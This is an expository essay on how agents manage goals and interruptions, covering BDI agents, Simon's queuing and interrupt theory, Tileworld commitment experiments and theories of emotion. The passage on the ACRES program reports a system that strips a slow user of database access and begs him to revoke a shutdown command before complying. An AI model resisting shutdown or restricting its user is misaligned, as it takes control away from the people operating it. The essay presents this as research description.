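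The trained network made no mistakes in 300 test runs. Its internal activity was nearly the same when it added sugar to coffee as when it added sugar to tea, but small differences encoded which drink it was making. It had not formed a separate unit for each subtask. After retraining, it also served all three of the waiter's customers correctly.

This way of storing context explains many of the slips. Botvinick and Plaut added random noise to the network's internal activity to imitate distraction. A little noise degraded the network's record of its place in the task but usually didn't disrupt the current subtask, so most errors came at the start of the next one. The network might add sugar twice, or add cream to tea after the sugar, as if it were making coffee. The odds of adding cream to tea were 0.02 when training had included five times as much tea-making as coffee-making, 0.07 when the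 two were equal, and 0.15 when coffee-making was five times as common. People's slips also tend towards the more familiar task.

As noise increased, the network's behaviour became disorganised in much the same way as HH's. The proportion of actions unconnected with any completed subtask rose from 1 per cent at a noise level of 0.1 to 58 per cent at 0.5. Omissions made up a growing share of the errors, as they do in more severely impaired patients. Cooper and Shallice's program had not reproduced this relationship between severity and omissions.

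Halfway through adding cream, the model's internal patterns for "sugar already added" and "sugar not yet added" were at their most similar, so noise at that point easily turned one into the other. The mistake then appeared several steps later. Botvinick and Plaut concluded that an interruption in the middle of a subtask should cause more errors than one at the end, which one would not guess from where slips occur. Botvinick and a colleague then tested this on people making cup after cup of coffee, who did make more errors when interrupted in the middle of a subtask.

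Cooper and Shallice replied in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (2006), using further simulations to argue that explaining the flexibility of behaviour requires explicit schemas and goals that affect it. For example, someone who finds that a colleague has already put milk in the coffee skips that step, even if this has never happened before, because she knows its purpose. A network that has learned only which actions follow which may also skip the step if its training covered such a case, but it has no representation of the step's purpose to use when its training didn't. Botvinick and Plaut answered in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006) that their critics had mistaken superficial details of the implementation for fundamental features of the theory.

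Later work supports part of each side's case. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to new circumstances and their choices depended on more than the statistics of past sequences. This counts against accounts based purely on sequences, but not against all accounts based on learning. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* criticises Botvinick and Plaut's network for its implausible training and its lack of goals. It proposes to fix both with reinforcement learning, in a network that still has no built-in schemas.

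Brain imaging has found some hierarchical organisation. According to Pezzulo and colleagues' summary, areas towards the back of the lateral frontal cortex deal with immediate responses, those further forward with the rules of the current task, and those furthest forward with the particular occasion. But we can't tell from such a map whether the areas started out with these roles or learned them. Pezzulo and colleagues also leave open whether the levels differ in how much information they handle, how far into the future they extend, or what goals they serve.

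In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent learns subroutines that each have their own subgoal, and it receives an internal reward for reaching a subgoal as well as the ordinary reward for completing the task. This predicts that a setback on the way to a subgoal should register even if it makes no difference to the task as a whole. In 2011, Ribas-Fernandes, Botvinick and colleagues tested this prediction with a video game in which people drove a truck to collect a package and deliver it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped further from the truck without changing the total length of the journey. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, increased with the extra distance to the package.

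The players' brains were apparently tracking the subgoal separately from the overall goal, which favours Cooper and Shallice's view that people represent goals explicitly. This result doesn't show that the hierarchy was built in, since the players learned about the package from the instructions. A network might also learn to represent subgoals without a designer giving it a node for each one. It would then have the goals that Cooper and Shallice consider essential, without the fixed schemas that Botvinick and Plaut object to.

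## Keeping to, postponing and dropping goals

While a nanny drives towards the first baby, the second baby's battery and the third baby's injury have to wait. The nursemaid must decide how long these problems can wait, how long the nanny should keep trying if the first baby crawls off again, and when to call the nanny back because the trip no longer serves a purpose. Simon thought an agent could manage much of this with simple mechanisms for taking goals in turn and ending them.

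### When a queue is enough

The light workload that Simon required for queuing may seem overcautious, since a nanny that finishes each job before starting the next could eventually get through any load below 100 per cent. Suppose its jobs take ten minutes each and requests arrive at random. If the jobs take up a share *ρ* of the nanny's time, queuing theory gives the average wait before it starts a job, in minutes, as

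wait = 5*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

When the jobs take up half the nanny's time, the wait averages 5 minutes. It averages 20 minutes when they take up 80 per cent, and 45 minutes at 90 per cent. If the babies need help within half an hour, a nanny that is busy 90 per cent of the time will often arrive too late, although it is idle for six minutes in every hour.

Babies need to ask for a recharge well before their batteries run out, even when the recharge point is free half the time. Suppose six babies each need ten minutes there every two hours. If all six ask at once, the last has to wait 50 minutes. They will all be safe if they ask an hour before their batteries run out, but if they ask only 20 minutes before, the last three will run out of charge. Simon made the same point about hunger, which has to begin early enough for the animal's reserves to last through the expected search for food.

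For needs that return regularly, such as sleep, an agent can instead follow a fixed cycle and give each goal its own period. This guarantees every goal a turn, but a need that arises just after its turn has to wait for almost a whole cycle. Neither device can save a baby that reaches the ditch while the nanny is busy with a ten-minute job, so the agent also needs a way to interrupt itself.

An agent can also serve several concerns through one goal by giving the goal several criteria. Simon's example is a gentleman who dresses for dinner and eats, with a knife and fork, roast beef that he has obtained legally. He has achieved his goal only when he has met all the criteria, so when deciding whether he has finished, one could equally well describe the goal as satisfying his hunger or as dining in his dinner jacket.

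### Four ways to end a goal

In a queue, the next goal starts only when the current one ends. Simon listed four rules for ending a goal, illustrated here with a nursemaid looking for a nanny to send to the injured baby.

| Rule | The nursemaid stops looking when |
|---|---|
| Achievement | it has found the nearest free nanny |
| Good enough ("satisficing") | it has found a nanny that can arrive within three minutes |
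| Impatience | it has looked for 20 seconds, and it sends the best nanny found so far |
| Discouragement | it has tried every way of finding a nanny and none has worked |

An agent with only the first rule could search forever for something that does not exist. A discouragement rule might have helped Rhodes's agent, which kept repeating an action that had failed. The other rules also have risks. An impatient agent, for instance, may give up just before it would have succeeded. Simon expected designers to combine the rules. For example, the nursemaid might accept any nanny that can arrive within three minutes, but settle for the best one available after 20 seconds.

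All four rules concern progress on the current goal, so an agent can't use them to tell when a different goal has become more worth pursuing. It could compare its goals at every moment, but it would then spend much of its time doing so.

### Intentions as settled questions

In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people avoid this by forming intentions, and that an intention is more than a strong desire. Suppose a woman wants to visit her sister on Saturday and also wants to go to a concert that evening in another town. She can reasonably want both, but once she intends to visit her sister, she cannot consistently intend to go to the concert as well. The intention settles the question, so she stops comparing the two and starts planning the journey. It also filters her later options. If a friend invites her to lunch on Saturday, she can refuse without working out how much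 she would enjoy it.

On Thursday she may feel more like going to the concert. If her intention were just her strongest desire, it would change then, and neither she nor her sister could plan around it. Bratman thought people need intentions because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate their actions with other people and with their own later actions.

Adding a small bonus to a desire would not make it as stable as an intention. The bonus that stopped the hungry and thirsty animal from dithering protects only what the animal is doing now, whereas the woman's intention for Saturday stops her from buying a concert ticket on Tuesday. Someone who thinks desires are enough could add a standing desire to keep to one's plans. If that desire settled questions and ruled out options as intentions do, the remaining disagreement would be mostly about what to call it.

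The filter cannot be absolute, or the woman would still go to her sister's if her father collapsed that morning. In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Martha Pollack, who worked with Bratman on applying his ideas to AI, describes an agent that ignores options that conflict with its plans unless they look important enough to trigger an override. Bratman's filter checks importance only when there is such a conflict. It therefore lets through motives that fit the agent's plans, even those that the attention filter described earlier would block for not being insistent enough.

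### Belief-desire-intention programs

Programmers turned these ideas into belief-desire-intention agents. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, describe such an agent as having beliefs about the world, goals it wishes to accomplish, and intentions, which are goals it has adopted together with plans for achieving them. It usually takes its plans from a library that the designer has written. A cycle that includes Bratman's filter might run like this:

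1. Update beliefs from the latest information.
2. Work out which new goals the agent could adopt.
3. Discard those that conflict with existing intentions, unless they trigger an override.
4. Adopt some of the remaining goals and choose a plan for each.
5. Carry out the next step of a plan.
6. Drop any intention that the agent believes it has achieved or cannot achieve, and return to step 1.

Suppose the nursemaid intends to recharge the second baby and has assigned the only free nanny to the job. A report that a toy is out of place suggests a new goal, but tidying would need the same nanny, so the nursemaid discards that goal. A report that the first baby is near the ditch also suggests a goal that conflicts with the plan, but this one triggers the override. The nursemaid then has to decide what to do about recharging the second baby, which it has started and still wants to achieve.

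### The life cycle of a goal

*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) sets out formal rules for how an agent pursues, suspends and resumes goals. BDI stands for belief-desire-intention. A goal that the agent has adopted but not yet acted on is pending. When the agent starts to pursue the goal, it becomes active, and the agent finds a plan for it. The agent can suspend the goal, which pauses the plan, and resume it later. Since the world may have changed in the meantime, the agent must then check whether the old plan still works or whether it has to start again.

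The agent can also end a goal by dropping it, which means just stopping, or by aborting it, which means cleaning up first, as when a Mars rover tells mission control that it is abandoning an experiment. A nanny that dropped the goal of carrying a baby to the infirmary might leave the baby in the middle of the floor, while one that aborted it would first take the baby somewhere safe.

A goal to achieve something has a success condition and a failure condition. The agent checks both while it carries out the plan and again when the plan ends. An agent can complete a plan without achieving its goal. For example, if a nanny follows every step for recharging a baby but the plug is loose, the battery stays low and the nanny has to choose another plan.

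Goals to maintain something work differently, because they don't end when the desired condition is met. Harland and colleagues' example is a rover that must keep its battery at 10 per cent or more. While the charge is sufficient, the goal is in a fourth state, monitoring, in which the agent watches the battery but takes no action. If the charge falls below 10 per cent, the agent adopts a recovery goal of bringing it up to 30 per cent. If the agent predicts such a fall, it adopts a preventative goal of charging to 60 per cent. In both cases, the original goal then returns to monitoring. It keeps running like one of Powers's control loops, and it also works as a motive generator.

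Under these rules, an agent whose preventative goal fails also drops the maintenance goal. A nursemaid that once failed to recharge a baby in time would stop watching that baby's battery, just when the baby most needed attention. Harland and colleagues suggest that the agent should try the recovery goal before dropping the maintenance goal, and note that a designer can already write this into the preventative plan.

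Harland and colleagues built a prototype to show that their rules can run. The rules keep an agent's goals in order, but they deliberately leave out how the agent decides to suspend or abort one. Their 2022 article provides some of the information needed for that decision. It describes how to estimate how close each goal is to completion from the resources the agent has used and the effects it has brought about. An agent could then finish a task that is almost done before turning to an opportunity that can wait.

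### A baby rescued by chance

Suppose the nursemaid suspends the recharging goal and sends the nanny to the ditch. Half a minute later, another baby bumps the first one away from the edge. What the nanny should do depends on how the designer specified the goal.

If the goal was to carry out a rescue, the nanny will finish the trip and pick up a baby that is already safe. If it was to have the first baby at least two metres from the ditch, the success condition is now true and the goal ends. The nanny may still need to clean up, for instance by closing a gate it opened on the way. In *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues make an agent clean up whenever its goal succeeds in the middle of a plan. In their example, a robot on its way to help carry the survivor of an air crash learns that the survivor is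 already back at base, so it abandons the trip and resumes its search.

The nursemaid can then resume the recharging goal. The second baby has nine and a half minutes of charge left, but the nursemaid is now on the other side of the nursery and needs a new route. It would also return to monitoring its separate goal of keeping all the babies away from the ditch, because the first baby might crawl back.

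All this depends on what the nursemaid believes. If the nursemaid doesn't see the lucky collision, the trip continues. If the nursemaid mistakes another baby for the first one, the rescue may end while the first baby is still at the edge.

### Bold and cautious agents

Better information helps only if the agent uses it to reconsider its goals, and reconsidering takes time. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied how often an agent should reconsider. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, the world of tiles and holes in which Gordon later tested GRUE. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious ones reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time on checks that made no difference. Cautious agents could do better when the world changed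 quickly, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared.

The time spent reconsidering also matters. Suppose a nanny's trip has ten steps of 6 seconds each, and reconsidering takes 2 seconds. A bold nanny, who doesn't reconsider during the trip, takes 60 seconds. A cautious one, who reconsiders after each step, takes 80. If the reason for the trip disappears halfway through, the cautious nanny stops after 40 seconds, 20 seconds sooner than the bold one. Caution therefore saves time overall only if more than half of all trips become pointless halfway through. If reconsidering takes half a second, that threshold falls to about 15 per cent.

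Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to keep itself fuelled, build stockpiles of tiles and match tiles to holes by shape. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. More committed agents tended to do better, though beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed grew as the world changed faster, then shrank. It was not statistically significant at the slowest or fastest rate.

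Pollack explains the rise and fall by the time an agent spends considering new options and the opportunities it misses by ignoring them. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to consider them, so filtering saves little. As changes become more frequent, reconsidering takes up more valuable time, but ignoring new options also makes the agent miss more good ones. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything.

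Unlike the cautious agents in the earlier experiments, Pollack's least committed agent never gained a clear advantage, even in a fast world. Each reconsideration may have taken her agents longer, and her filtering strategy let important options override a plan, so even a committed agent could respond to some changes. Neither set of experiments identifies a degree of commitment that would suit every agent, but both show that constant reconsideration can make an agent less effective, as one would expect from Bratman's argument.

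### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

If forming an intention settles the question of what to do, people should think differently before and after they form one. The psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer proposed this in their Rubicon model, named after the river Julius Caesar crossed to commit himself to war. In a 1987 study, they interrupted people who were choosing between two tasks, or who had just chosen, and asked what they had been thinking about. Those still choosing thought more about what each task had to offer, and those who had chosen thought more about how to carry it out. This shows a change in what people think about, but not in how they value the goal.

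In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, offers an explanation for why people put off tasks that turn out not to be so bad. He argues that someone pursuing a goal develops a kind of tunnel vision and finds it unpleasant to give up, even if they no longer care much about the result. Because the brain is liable to overcommit in this way, it has to be cautious when it selects a goal, and it favours quick and certain rewards. A man may therefore avoid his tax return for weeks, then start it and find that he wants to finish.

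O'Reilly and his colleagues simulated a rat that chooses between meat, water, sugar and vegetables in a cross-shaped maze. The rat has two needs at a time, such as thirst and a lack of vitamins. Separate networks represent the outcomes it wants, its plans for reaching them, and whether each plan is worth the effort. The networks influence one another until they settle on one goal. The rat keeps this goal active while it travels, and progress towards the goal triggers bursts of simulated dopamine.

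This shows how a network could choose a goal and hold on to it. It is not evidence that people value goals in two different ways, which O'Reilly says future models will need to reproduce. He also says that some people do the hardest task first to escape the dread of it. Without a way to measure that dread beforehand, his explanation of procrastination can account for both putting a task off and doing it first.

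*Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) provides more direct evidence of overcommitment. Players had to keep selecting a goal until they reached a set target and earned a reward. Aenugu and O'Doherty tested whether they would choose the goal most likely to succeed from then on or the one on which they had already made the most progress.

Suppose a player in such a game needs seven cards of one suit and has five hearts and two spades. The odds then change so that 10% of the cards on offer are hearts and 60% are spades. Completing the hearts will take another 20 cards on average, but completing the spades only about eight. A player who looked ahead would switch to spades, while one guided by past progress would stay with hearts.

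People in the experiment favoured goals they had already made progress on, which lowered their performance. Aenugu and O'Doherty explain this with a model in which a goal gains momentum from each success, so the player stays committed to it when conditions change. They argue that this tendency can be useful outside the laboratory, where rewards may be far apart and a person who switched goals after every setback might never finish anything that takes years. People can also adjust how much they persist. According to Caltech's *What Makes Us Persist Toward Long-Term Goals?*, telling players the odds that one suit would dominate changed how they played.

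These results support the view that pursuing a goal makes people reluctant to leave it, but they can be explained without two distinct states. Momentum builds gradually as a person makes progress. If the decision itself changes how people value a goal, they should become noticeably more reluctant to switch as soon as they decide, before they have made any progress. An experiment could distinguish the two accounts by offering people a better alternative right after they decide.

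### A driver and monitor for language-model agents

Agents built on large language models face the same problems when they work through long tasks. In *Unified Mind Model*, Hu and Ying (2025) propose managing these agents' goals with two components, a driver and a monitor. They had completed the design by March 2023, when such agents were new. The design follows global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes exchange information through a shared central process. Here a language model does the central planning, and the specialised processes are tools such as web search and memory.

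The driver sets goals by adding instructions to the language model's prompt. Some instructions are permanent, such as to excel as a teacher, while others last only for a task or subtask. The agent can also have fixed responses that certain triggers set off without going through the language model.

At each step, the monitor checks whether the task is complete, whether it needs a new subtask, and whether the agent has exceeded a set number of steps. The monitor stops the task if the agent has exceeded this limit. The completion check and the step limit correspond to Simon's rules of achievement and impatience. The design has no explicit rule for discouragement, so an agent that had tried every available method might continue until it reached the step limit. Hu and Ying also don't specify how the driver should choose between competing goals, or what happens to a task that the agent sets aside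 and later resumes.

Hu and Ying based MindOS, a system that lets people build agents without programming, on this design. They report no experiments on it and don't compare it with a simpler agent, so there is no evidence yet that the driver and monitor help. They acknowledge that the driver is still far from human motivation. A useful test would be to run the same language model with and without the two components on a set of long tasks, some of which become impossible or unnecessary partway through. The test would measure how often each agent finished the tasks that still mattered and how much time it spent on the others.

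## Interrupting the agent: emotion as a control mechanism

Hu and Ying's monitor checks a task after each step, so it detects trouble promptly only if the steps are short. If a baby reaches the ditch during a ten-minute job, with two minutes left to save it, a nursemaid that reads reports only between jobs will find out in time about one time in five. Even then, it may not have time to send a nanny.

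### Simon's interrupt system

Simon concluded that an agent that does one thing at a time must have two more mechanisms if some of its needs have deadlines. The first is a noticing process that watches for trouble all or nearly all the time while the main activity continues. This process can run on separate machinery, or a single processor can switch to it briefly and often. A check that takes a tenth of a second every two seconds would use 5 per cent of the processor's time. The second is a way for the noticing process to interrupt the current activity, which the agent may later resume or abandon.

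Simon named three kinds of need that call for an interruption. The first comes from unexpected events in the surroundings, such as a loud noise that warns of danger. The second comes from the body, usually because it is running low on something such as food or water. The resulting drive interrupts when it passes a threshold. It normally grows faster when the body can store less of what it needs, so thirst becomes urgent sooner than hunger. The third comes from associations in memory. For example, a woman reading on a train may remember that she left the stove on.

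Simon linked this system to emotion because a sudden, intense stimulus tends to have three effects together. It replaces the current goals with new ones, arouses the autonomic nervous system (which controls heart rate and sweating, among other functions), and produces feelings that people describe as emotional. He thought the change of goals came first and the feelings came from the bodily arousal. To support this, he cited evidence that animals still display emotional behaviour after losing most of the connections between the central and autonomic nervous systems.

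Interruptions of this kind are mostly useful. A trained soldier who hears aircraft approaching stops what he is doing and begins a long sequence of purposeful actions. Emotion becomes disruptive when the stimulus is so persistent that it also interrupts the agent's response to it. If the nursemaid needs 15 seconds to plan a rescue and the same warning makes it start again every five seconds, it will never finish the plan.

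Simon's theory also explains why practice makes people calmer. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road. With experience, she replaces the goal of talking with the goal of talking while keeping her balance, and fewer events interrupt her. Her corrections also improve, so they no longer cause another wobble that interrupts her. But a person who fails to deal with an emergency may learn to react more hastily and less sensibly the next time.

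The same two possibilities make the theory hard to test on social life. Other people are the most active and unpredictable part of a person's surroundings, so dealings with them should be emotional. As people grow up, they learn to recognise more signs that someone else's reaction needs attention, which should make social situations more emotional, but they also learn to predict those reactions, which should have the opposite effect. Simon admitted that his theory does not predict which effect will be larger.

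Interruption and emotion can also occur separately. A ringing phone can interrupt a cook who feels little about it, and a person may be deeply content without being interrupted. Simon acknowledged that his theory probably did not cover the intense emotion someone may feel while listening to music. His argument establishes that an agent with deadlines needs an interrupt system, but the claim that this system is emotion rests on a partial resemblance between the two.

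### Signals that put the whole agent in a mode

The psychologists Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, built on Simon's theory but objected that emotions often outlast the event that caused them. Someone alone in a house who hears a door open stops watching television at once, then stays wary for some time. An interrupt explains why the person stops watching but not why the wariness lasts, so Oatley and Johnson-Laird proposed that an emotion also holds the mind in a particular mode until the person has dealt with the new priority or given it up.

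In their theory, the mind consists of many partly independent processes that exchange two kinds of signal. One kind has content, such as a report that the first baby is 30 centimetres from the ditch. The other has no content and switches some processes on and others off throughout the system. Similarly, when a fire bell rings, everyone in the building stops work, even if they don't know where the fire is. Because the signal needs no interpretation, it can prepare the whole system for action before slower reasoning has worked out what to do.

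These signals occur at junctures in a plan, usually when the agent's estimate of its chances of success changes. Oatley and Johnson-Laird described five basic modes:

| Emotion | What has happened | What the agent tends to do |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | the parts of the plan are succeeding | continue, with adjustments |
| Sadness | a major plan has failed, or the agent has lost an active goal | do nothing, or look for a new plan |
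| Anxiety | something threatens the agent's safety | stop, watch the surroundings, perhaps escape |
| Anger | something is blocking the current plan | try harder, perhaps attack |
| Disgust | something tastes or smells foul | reject it or withdraw |

A full adult emotion usually includes a conscious judgement of what has happened, in addition to a mode. For example, a man may talk loudly and lean forward but not feel angry until someone asks him why he is angry. More complex emotions such as jealousy and remorse combine one of the five modes with a more detailed interpretation. The intensity of an emotion depends on how much of the system the mode has taken over.

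The nursemaid could use such a mode after a baby nearly falls into the ditch. An anxious mode might make every nanny patrol the edge more often for ten minutes, without a separate order to each one. The designer would have to decide how long the mode should last, since extra patrols leave less time for charging batteries.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird chose these five emotions mainly because people in different cultures recognise the facial expressions that go with them. This suggests that the expressions are widespread, but it is weaker evidence that each one corresponds to a single internal signal. They expected later research to change the number, and acknowledged that no one could say fully how the system would behave without simulating it.

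### A database program with concerns

The psychologist Nico Frijda proposed that emotions arise when an event affects one of a person's concerns, the deep needs that produce particular goals. An important concern has "control precedence", meaning it draws attention away from less important activities. Frijda and Swagerman built this idea into a program called ACRES in the 1980s. *Analysis of a model of emotions*, by Moffat, Frijda and Phaf, later examined how the program behaved.

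ACRES answers questions about a database. Its concerns, from most to least important, include staying alive, getting prompt input, getting accurate input, getting varied input, answering the user's questions, and switching its debugging reports on and off. If the user types slowly, it complains about waiting. If he ignores its complaints, it gradually takes away his right to change the database and then his right to read it. When he enters the shutdown command, it begs him to revoke it and won't shut down unless he enters the command again.

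In one session, the user kept telling ACRES to switch off debugging when it was already off, and sometimes paused before typing. When he then asked what it had last experienced, it reported self-hatred at 89 per cent, anger at 88 and disgust at 79. A monitor chose these labels by classifying the program's state according to Frijda's theory. The theory is therefore precise enough for a program to apply, but a user who finds the labels plausible may be interpreting the program as he would a person.

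ACRES could be angry one moment and happy the next, because it had almost no memory of what had just happened. It also praised and scolded the same user at once. When someone typed the same command repeatedly and fast, it thanked them for not keeping it waiting and complained that they were boring. Oatley and Johnson-Laird's modes would help with both faults, since each mode persists for a while and tends to inhibit the others.

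Moffat and colleagues traced the contradictory messages to the planner. Each concern sent it a goal, and it returned a finished plan that no other concern could inspect beforehand. They recommended letting every concern evaluate a plan while the planner is still building it. This would also help explain how people control their emotions. An employee may be furious with his boss, but his concern for his job can veto a plan to say so.

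Another fault of ACRES was that it distinguished emotion from ordinary motivation only by an arbitrary cut-off, counting the first four concerns as emotional because they were more important than the last two. Moffat and colleagues proposed a better distinction, in which a concern first triggers its usual response and becomes emotional only if that response fails or seems likely to fail. A hungry animal that knows where to find food is merely motivated. If it goes there and finds nothing, it may become angry, then frustrated, then despairing. If someone then offers it food, it feels great relief, although it may be no hungrier than when it set out.

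This proposal fits Simon's cyclist, who becomes calmer as her usual responses become more reliable. It handles pleasant surprises less well, because someone who unexpectedly wins a prize has no failed response to overcome. Moffat and colleagues did not build the improved version. ACRES met most of their original requirements, but this only weakly supports Frijda's theory, because he was one of the group and they drew up the requirements after ACRES was written.

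### Emotions as links between needs and goals

In ACRES, concerns send goals directly to the planner. The evolutionary psychologist Del Giudice, in *A general motivational architecture for human and animal personality*, puts emotions between the two. His General Architecture of Motivation has one set of mechanisms for lasting biological aims and another for the particular goals an animal is pursuing at the moment.

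The first set consists of motivational systems, each of which serves an aim such as physical safety, status, mating or the care of offspring. Del Giudice tentatively lists 16 for humans. These systems guide behavior indirectly by triggering emotions, which pass broad goals to a general system for pursuing goals. That system turns these goals into more specific ones and sends the most pressing to the mechanisms that choose actions.

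Suppose a small child loses sight of her father in a shop. Her attachment system, which keeps her close to the people who look after her, detects the separation and triggers distress. The distress supplies the goal of getting back to him, and the goal-pursuit system turns that goal into an action, such as looking down the next aisle. If that doesn't work, the attachment system may trigger anger, and she may yell. When she finds him, the attachment system triggers relief, which ends the search. A single motivational system therefore produces several emotions, depending on how well the animal is doing at reaching the goal.

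Earlier evolutionary theories treated each emotion as a program that coordinates attention, memory, the body and behaviour. If there are dozens of such programs, something has to coordinate them too. Del Giudice added 10 to 20 motivational systems to do this, partly by strengthening or inhibiting one another. For instance, a child who becomes frightened stops playing. Moods coordinate the motivational systems in turn, by keeping a running estimate of how well things are going in general. After a week of failures, a low mood might make several systems more sensitive to threats and less sensitive to opportunities.

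The architecture allows for exceptions, such as a loud noise that triggers fear without going through a motivational system. It also counts hunger as an emotion, whereas Moffat and colleagues would do so only when the search for food went badly. Del Giudice presents it as a framework with plausible but speculative assumptions. Its flexibility makes it useful for comparing species, but almost any pattern of behaviour could fit some choice of systems and connections. A working model of one species would be easier to test.

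### Emotion as a by-product

Unlike these theories, which all give emotion a function, Sloman (2004) argued in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* that many emotional states have no function of their own. In 1981, he and Monica Croucher had proposed that any robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms that could interrupt or alter its other processes. These mechanisms have to act quickly, so they will sometimes be wrong, or disturb the robot when it would do better to carry on. The robot could therefore have emotional states even though nobody had built in a component to produce them.

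The 1981 paper claimed only that the mechanisms intelligent robots require make emotions possible. Sloman complained that many readers took it to claim that the robots require emotions. Similarly, a town needs roads, and enough cars on them will cause traffic jams, but the town doesn't need the jams.

Sloman called the fast mechanisms alarms. Different alarms can produce different emotions, depending on where they get their information and what they affect. He distinguished at least three classes of emotion, which correspond to the three layers of his proposed human architecture.

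Primary emotions involve the reactive layer, the fast processes that respond without comparing possible futures. A pedestrian jumps back from a speeding car before thinking about it. Secondary emotions also involve the deliberative layer, the slower processes that plan, decide, and can represent things that are not happening now. If she later realises that her son crosses the same road every day, the thought alone can frighten her. Tertiary emotions disrupt meta-management, the processes that monitor and redirect thinking. She may decide to stop worrying and finish her work, but find that the worry keeps coming back. Sloman's group studied grief as this kind of loss of control.

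An insect might have something like the first class, but it can't have the third, because an agent must have some control over its thoughts before it can lose that control. Sloman asks why a goldfish cannot long for its mother, and suggests that the reason may be what its mind can represent rather than how it can behave. He also doubts that fear in insects, rabbits and people shares a common mechanism, which counts against treating fear as one of a few basic emotions.

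Sloman also disagrees with Oatley and Johnson-Laird about how long emotions last. They cite evidence from faces and bodily changes that emotions usually last for seconds, or minutes at most. Sloman argues that a man can be jealous for years, even while he is absorbed in a film and not thinking of his rival. In his view, the jealousy is a disposition that affects the man when something reminds him of the rival or when other demands on his attention ease. The two sides are partly using "emotion" for different things, since a lasting disposition can cause many brief episodes.

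Much of the wider dispute can be settled in a similar way, by specifying what "emotion" means. Sloman accepts that agents need alarms, and Simon accepts that persistent interruptions can be harmful. "Emotion" could refer to the alarm system, which has a function, or to the disturbance that system sometimes causes, which may have none. This leaves open whether agents also need the separate system of signals that Oatley and Johnson-Laird propose for maintaining a small number of modes. Sloman's argument implies that a designer should first find out whether ordinary alarms already produce the behaviour those signals are meant to explain.

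### Whether intelligence needs emotion

The best-known evidence that people need emotion to make good decisions comes from patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a man he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and the surgery to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some papers, and he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. Elliot also said that subjects that had once moved him no longer did.

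Damasio proposed that bodily feelings learned from experience normally mark some options as bad before a person has reasoned about them. His group tested this with the Iowa gambling task, in which players choose cards from four decks. In the original version, two decks pay $100 a card but include losses totaling $1,250 in every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card but include losses totaling $250 in every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, kept returning to the worse ones.

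In a 1997 study, Damasio's group also measured how much the players sweated. Before healthy players could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, they began to avoid them and to sweat more when they were about to choose from one. The patients showed no such warning response. Some of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged part of this account in 2004 by giving healthy people the same task but asking more detailed questions about each deck. Players who chose well could usually report enough about the decks to justify their choices, so there was little sign that their bodies were responding to something they weren't aware of. They also suggested another explanation for the patients' failure. The bad decks pay well at first, so players first learn to prefer them and then have to change their minds. Patients who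 had trouble reversing what they had learned would do badly even if their feelings were intact. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later rearranged the cards so that the bad decks showed their losses early, and similar patients performed about as well as healthy people.

Damasio's group replied that a player can know which decks are bad and still rely on bodily signals to act on that knowledge. This may be right, and it would explain why some patients knew which decks were bad but still chose from them. However, sweating before a choice doesn't show that the sweat, or the feeling that goes with it, influenced the choice. The bad decks also involved larger sums, which could make players more tense whether or not the tension helped them choose.

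Sloman's more basic objection was that even if the brain damage impairs both emotion and intelligence, this doesn't show that intelligence requires emotion, because both might depend on some third mechanism. A flat battery stops a car's headlights and starter motor from working, but the car doesn't need headlights to start. Damasio also proposed a specific way for feelings to guide decisions, but that mechanism needs evidence beyond the fact that the damage impairs both.

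Sloman also suspected that the claim that intelligence requires emotion often has little content. An agent without motives has no reason to act, and one without preferences cannot choose between actions. If "emotion" covers all motives and preferences, intelligence does require emotion, but studies of patients aren't needed to show this. If it covers only states in which one part of the mind disrupts another, emotion can interfere with intelligent behaviour.

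The gambling task illustrates the difference. A short program could keep the average result for each deck and choose the deck with the highest. After ten cards from every deck, its averages would be minus $25 for the bad decks and plus $25 for the good ones, so it would choose correctly without any equivalent of sweating. It would still need a preference for more money. The task doesn't require feelings, though people may well use them to do the same job.

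### Simulated anger

A researcher can build agents with and without some emotional state and compare them, instead of arguing about definitions. Matthias Scheutz, who had worked with Sloman on need sensors, set out a method for this in *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions* (2004). The researcher first defines the state by what it does in the architecture, then builds agents that have it and gives them a task. The researcher varies the agents' settings and surroundings, repeats the process with other kinds of agent, and compares how well each kind performs relative to the computing it uses. The method excludes programs that only look emotional, such as an online shopping assistant that shows a surprised face when a customer removes an item from the basket.

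In one experiment, simulated animals had to find food and water while competing with others. Some had a state that Scheutz labelled "anger". It grew when another agent touched them and faded afterwards, and it made them more likely to fight. If *A* is the level of anger, *s* the signal from being touched, *g* the strength of its effect and *k* the rate of fading, then

rate of change of *A* = *A* · (*g* · *s* − *k*)

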